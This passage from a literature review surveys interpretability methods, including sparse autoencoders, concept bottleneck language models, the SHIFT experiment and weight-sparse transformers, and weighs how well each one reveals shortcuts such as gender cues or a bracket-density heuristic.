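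The researchers suspect that larger pools split one concept into many narrow features. In a related problem called absorption, a broad feature stops responding to cases that a narrower one already covers. A feature for words starting with S may respond to 95% of them and ignore an arbitrary 5%. Similarly, a feature for "maternity ward" could absorb part of a feature for "woman". Someone looking for a gender shortcut would probably think the "maternity ward" feature was relevant to nursing and leave it in.

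*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that autoencoders specialised for the subject raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. The comparison with ordinary autoencoders may not be fair, because the paper used labels to choose the features, while its figures for ordinary autoencoders match those that Marks and colleagues obtained by human judgement. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites other researchers who found that classifiers built on autoencoder features had no consistent advantage, and that setting features to zero was ineffective for making a model forget a topic.

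Most of these results measure how well a method removes a shortcut. A method that uses labels to choose features can score well even if nobody could tell what the features mean, so a high score doesn't show that the autoencoder would expose an unsuspected shortcut.

### Language models with named concepts

Concept bottlenecks for text work the same way as those for images. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) scores concepts such as "food" in a restaurant review as positive, negative or unknown, and predicts the overall rating from those scores. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extends the design to large collections of text and to models that generate text. An earlier design had to query GPT-4 several times for each text, which limited it to 250 samples.

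These models can hide a shortcut in the same ways as the image models, including through leakage. For example, the pretrained model might raise the scores for food and service just because the review contains "9 / 10".

*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concepts at several layers of a language model instead of at one stage near the output. It compares this design with other concept-based methods on sorting news articles by topic, so the comparison doesn't show whether any of them would expose a shortcut better than a post-hoc method.

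The closest thing to a direct comparison on text seems to be the SHIFT experiment, although the literature may contain a closer one. Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with a concept bottleneck, adapted from a design for medical images, that classified each biography only by how closely the language model's representation matched a set of concepts. The bottleneck reduced the reliance on gender considerably, but less than SHIFT did. The experiment measured how well each method avoided or removed the shortcut. It did not test whether a person could tell from the bottleneck's concepts that it still used gender, as its 60.1% accuracy on gender suggests it did.

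### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the whole computation easier to read instead of adding a readable stage. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

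One circuit revealed a flaw that nobody had planted. The task was to decide whether a list in the code needed one closing bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text, so its measure of depth is roughly

depth signal ≈ (number of opening brackets) / (length of the text).

Two opening brackets average 0.2 over a text of 10 symbols but 0.02 over a text of 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. They also made the model add an extra bracket by putting unmatched ones in a comment before the list.

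This resembles a shortcut, since bracket density correlates with depth in typical code but isn't what the task requires. It is probably the best example of a readable language model exposing a problem that people weren't looking for. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. But Gao and colleagues compared the circuit sizes of the two kinds of model, which doesn't show whether post-hoc analysis of an ordinary model would have found the same flaw.

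The work was also slow, taking about a day for each of three circuits that the team chose because they looked simple. The team thinks the bracket circuit would have been hard to trace without examples of the task. An engineer looking for unsuspected shortcuts doesn't know which task to take examples from.

Computing power is a bigger obstacle. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team doesn't expect them to match the most capable ones. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes it as a challenge to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of the nonzero weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. This could make circuits easier to read without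 a task in mind, but the finding isn't about shortcuts.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. A sparse model used this way is a post-hoc explanation and may differ from the ordinary model, so an engineer who found a shortcut in it would still need to run a flip test on the ordinary model.
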